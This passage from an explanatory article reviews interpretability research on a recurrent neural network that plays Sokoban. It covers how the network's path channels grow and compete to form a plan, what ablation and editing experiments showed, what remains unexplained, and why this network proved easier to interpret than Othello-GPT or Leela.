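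But the network does not seem to work out the length of each route before choosing. In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer one, which arrived with higher activation. When they left three squares to complete on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one. The network normally chooses the shorter route because both start from nothing and grow at about the same speed, so the shorter one connects first.

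Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations in path channels to a learned *value function*, an estimate of how good each action is. They also call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, a term from AI safety for a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. The comparison to a value function has some basis, since targets spread positive values along a path and obstacles spread negative ones. But they acknowledge that it is loose, because the training reward falls with every step and these activations do not fall with the length of the route. Whether the network is a mesa-optimiser depends on whether competition between growing paths counts as pursuing a goal. The experiments show that the paths compete, but they cannot settle that question.

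### Tests of the path channels

In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a set of channels had carried over from the previous move, but let them recompute their values from the current picture and the other channels. The solve rate fell as follows:

| Channels without memory of the previous move | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
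| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The comparison between equal numbers of channels is the fair one, and it shows that the path channels hold most of the information the agent needs from one move to the next. The labels could still be wrong, because erasing a mislabelled channel would also do damage.

The researchers edited channels according to their labels in 10,000 positions and checked whether the agent switched to a different action that they had chosen. Edits to box-movement channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, and edits to agent-movement channels in 53.2%. Edits with probes succeeded in 82.5% of cases for box movement and 20.7% for agent movement. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the tests also included positions where it was. Edits to the next-action channels succeeded about 99% of the time, as expected for channels so close to the output.

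The researchers suggest that the probes did worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Researchers also used this account to repair a failure. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and its final network works at only one size. To run the recurrent layers on larger boards, researchers replaced that network with a small probe for the next action. The agent then solved zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 by 15, but no larger. The activations faded as the path grew, as one would expect if each kernel passes on slightly less than it receives. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, and the agent solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. With a factor of 1.4, the activations on one 40-by-40 board became chaotic and the plan got stuck in a loop. The success is impressive because the account predicted which weights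 to change, and in which direction, for boards the network had never trained on.

### What remains unexplained

The 21 unlabelled channels make up 22% of the total. Erasing the memory of all the channels outside the plan, which include these 21, lowered the solve rate by about a tenth, so at least some of them contribute.

A label also describes only part of what a channel does. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from the contents of the board and the future moves of the boxes and the agent. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 66.4% for box-movement channels, 50.8% for agent-movement channels and 48.0% for combined ones. For unlabelled channels it was 40.2%, not much lower. They consider these figures lower bounds because their simple predictor can't represent a half-formed path or a rejected one.

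Their account also leaves out most of what the memory c does. When they replaced c with its average value at the start of each move, performance fell by 21%. The same change to the hidden state h left the agent unable to solve any level, so they concentrated on h.

Some of the agent's behaviour has no explanation yet. It may push one box part of the way, move a second and then return to the first. This saves steps, but the researchers don't know how it decides when to switch. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues show a level in which the agent puts one box on a target, removes it to put another there, and repeats this indefinitely. Growing a path for each box does not by itself determine which target each box should go to.

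These findings come from one trained network, which the researchers labelled by hand. An automatic method found similar path channels and extension kernels in four other networks, most of which had the same pattern of inhibition between directions. Its labels agreed only moderately with the hand-made ones, with an F1 score of 73.7% for the movement channels. The researchers tested the network by removing or altering parts of it, but they did not replace those parts with the idealised kernels to see whether the agent could still solve levels.

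### Why the explanation went further here

Researchers have explained more of how the DRC builds a plan than of how Othello-GPT computes a board or how Leela chooses a sacrifice. Three features of the DRC probably helped, though no study has tested this by varying them one at a time.

The DRC's activations keep the layout of the board. Each path channel is a map of the board, apart from a shift of a square or two. In Othello-GPT, all 64 squares share one vector of 512 numbers, so researchers had to find a direction for each fact. Bush and colleagues looked for facts about single squares in the DRC partly because its activations keep this layout. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the network, and every feature they could interpret was already present in a single channel. For the agent's next action, the channels' F1 scores were on average 5.9 points higher than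 those of the features.

The network also uses the same weights at every square and every tick, so once researchers understand the kernel that extends a path to the right, they understand it everywhere on the board. The rule for neuron L1N421 in Othello-GPT holds only for a few squares in one column. Recurrence lets the DRC build on the path it has already computed, whereas a transformer can't feed a finished state back into its earlier layers.

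The plan forms over time, so researchers can hold the agent still and look at the same channels after every tick. This is how they first saw paths growing from both ends and retreating from walls. A transformer also computes in stages, but each layer has its own weights, so a description of one layer may not fit the next.

Preserving the spatial layout of the input may not fully explain why the DRC is better understood. Leela has a vector for every square, and the convolutional maze agent also keeps the layout of its input, but researchers have not produced a comparable account of either. The DRC is also small, with fewer than 500,000 parameters outside its final network, and several groups have studied the same design, which may account for some of the progress.

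A network can also represent a plan without recurrence. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained a non-recurrent convolutional network, and a probe that read all its layers predicted future box pushes with an F1 score of 84.5%, about the same as for the DRC. The plan formed mostly in the first four layers. Taufeeque and colleagues analysed only DRC networks and warn that other architectures may have learned a different algorithm. The convolutional network would be a good test of their interpretation, because it keeps the layout of the board and plays the same game but does not reuse its weights from one layer to the next.
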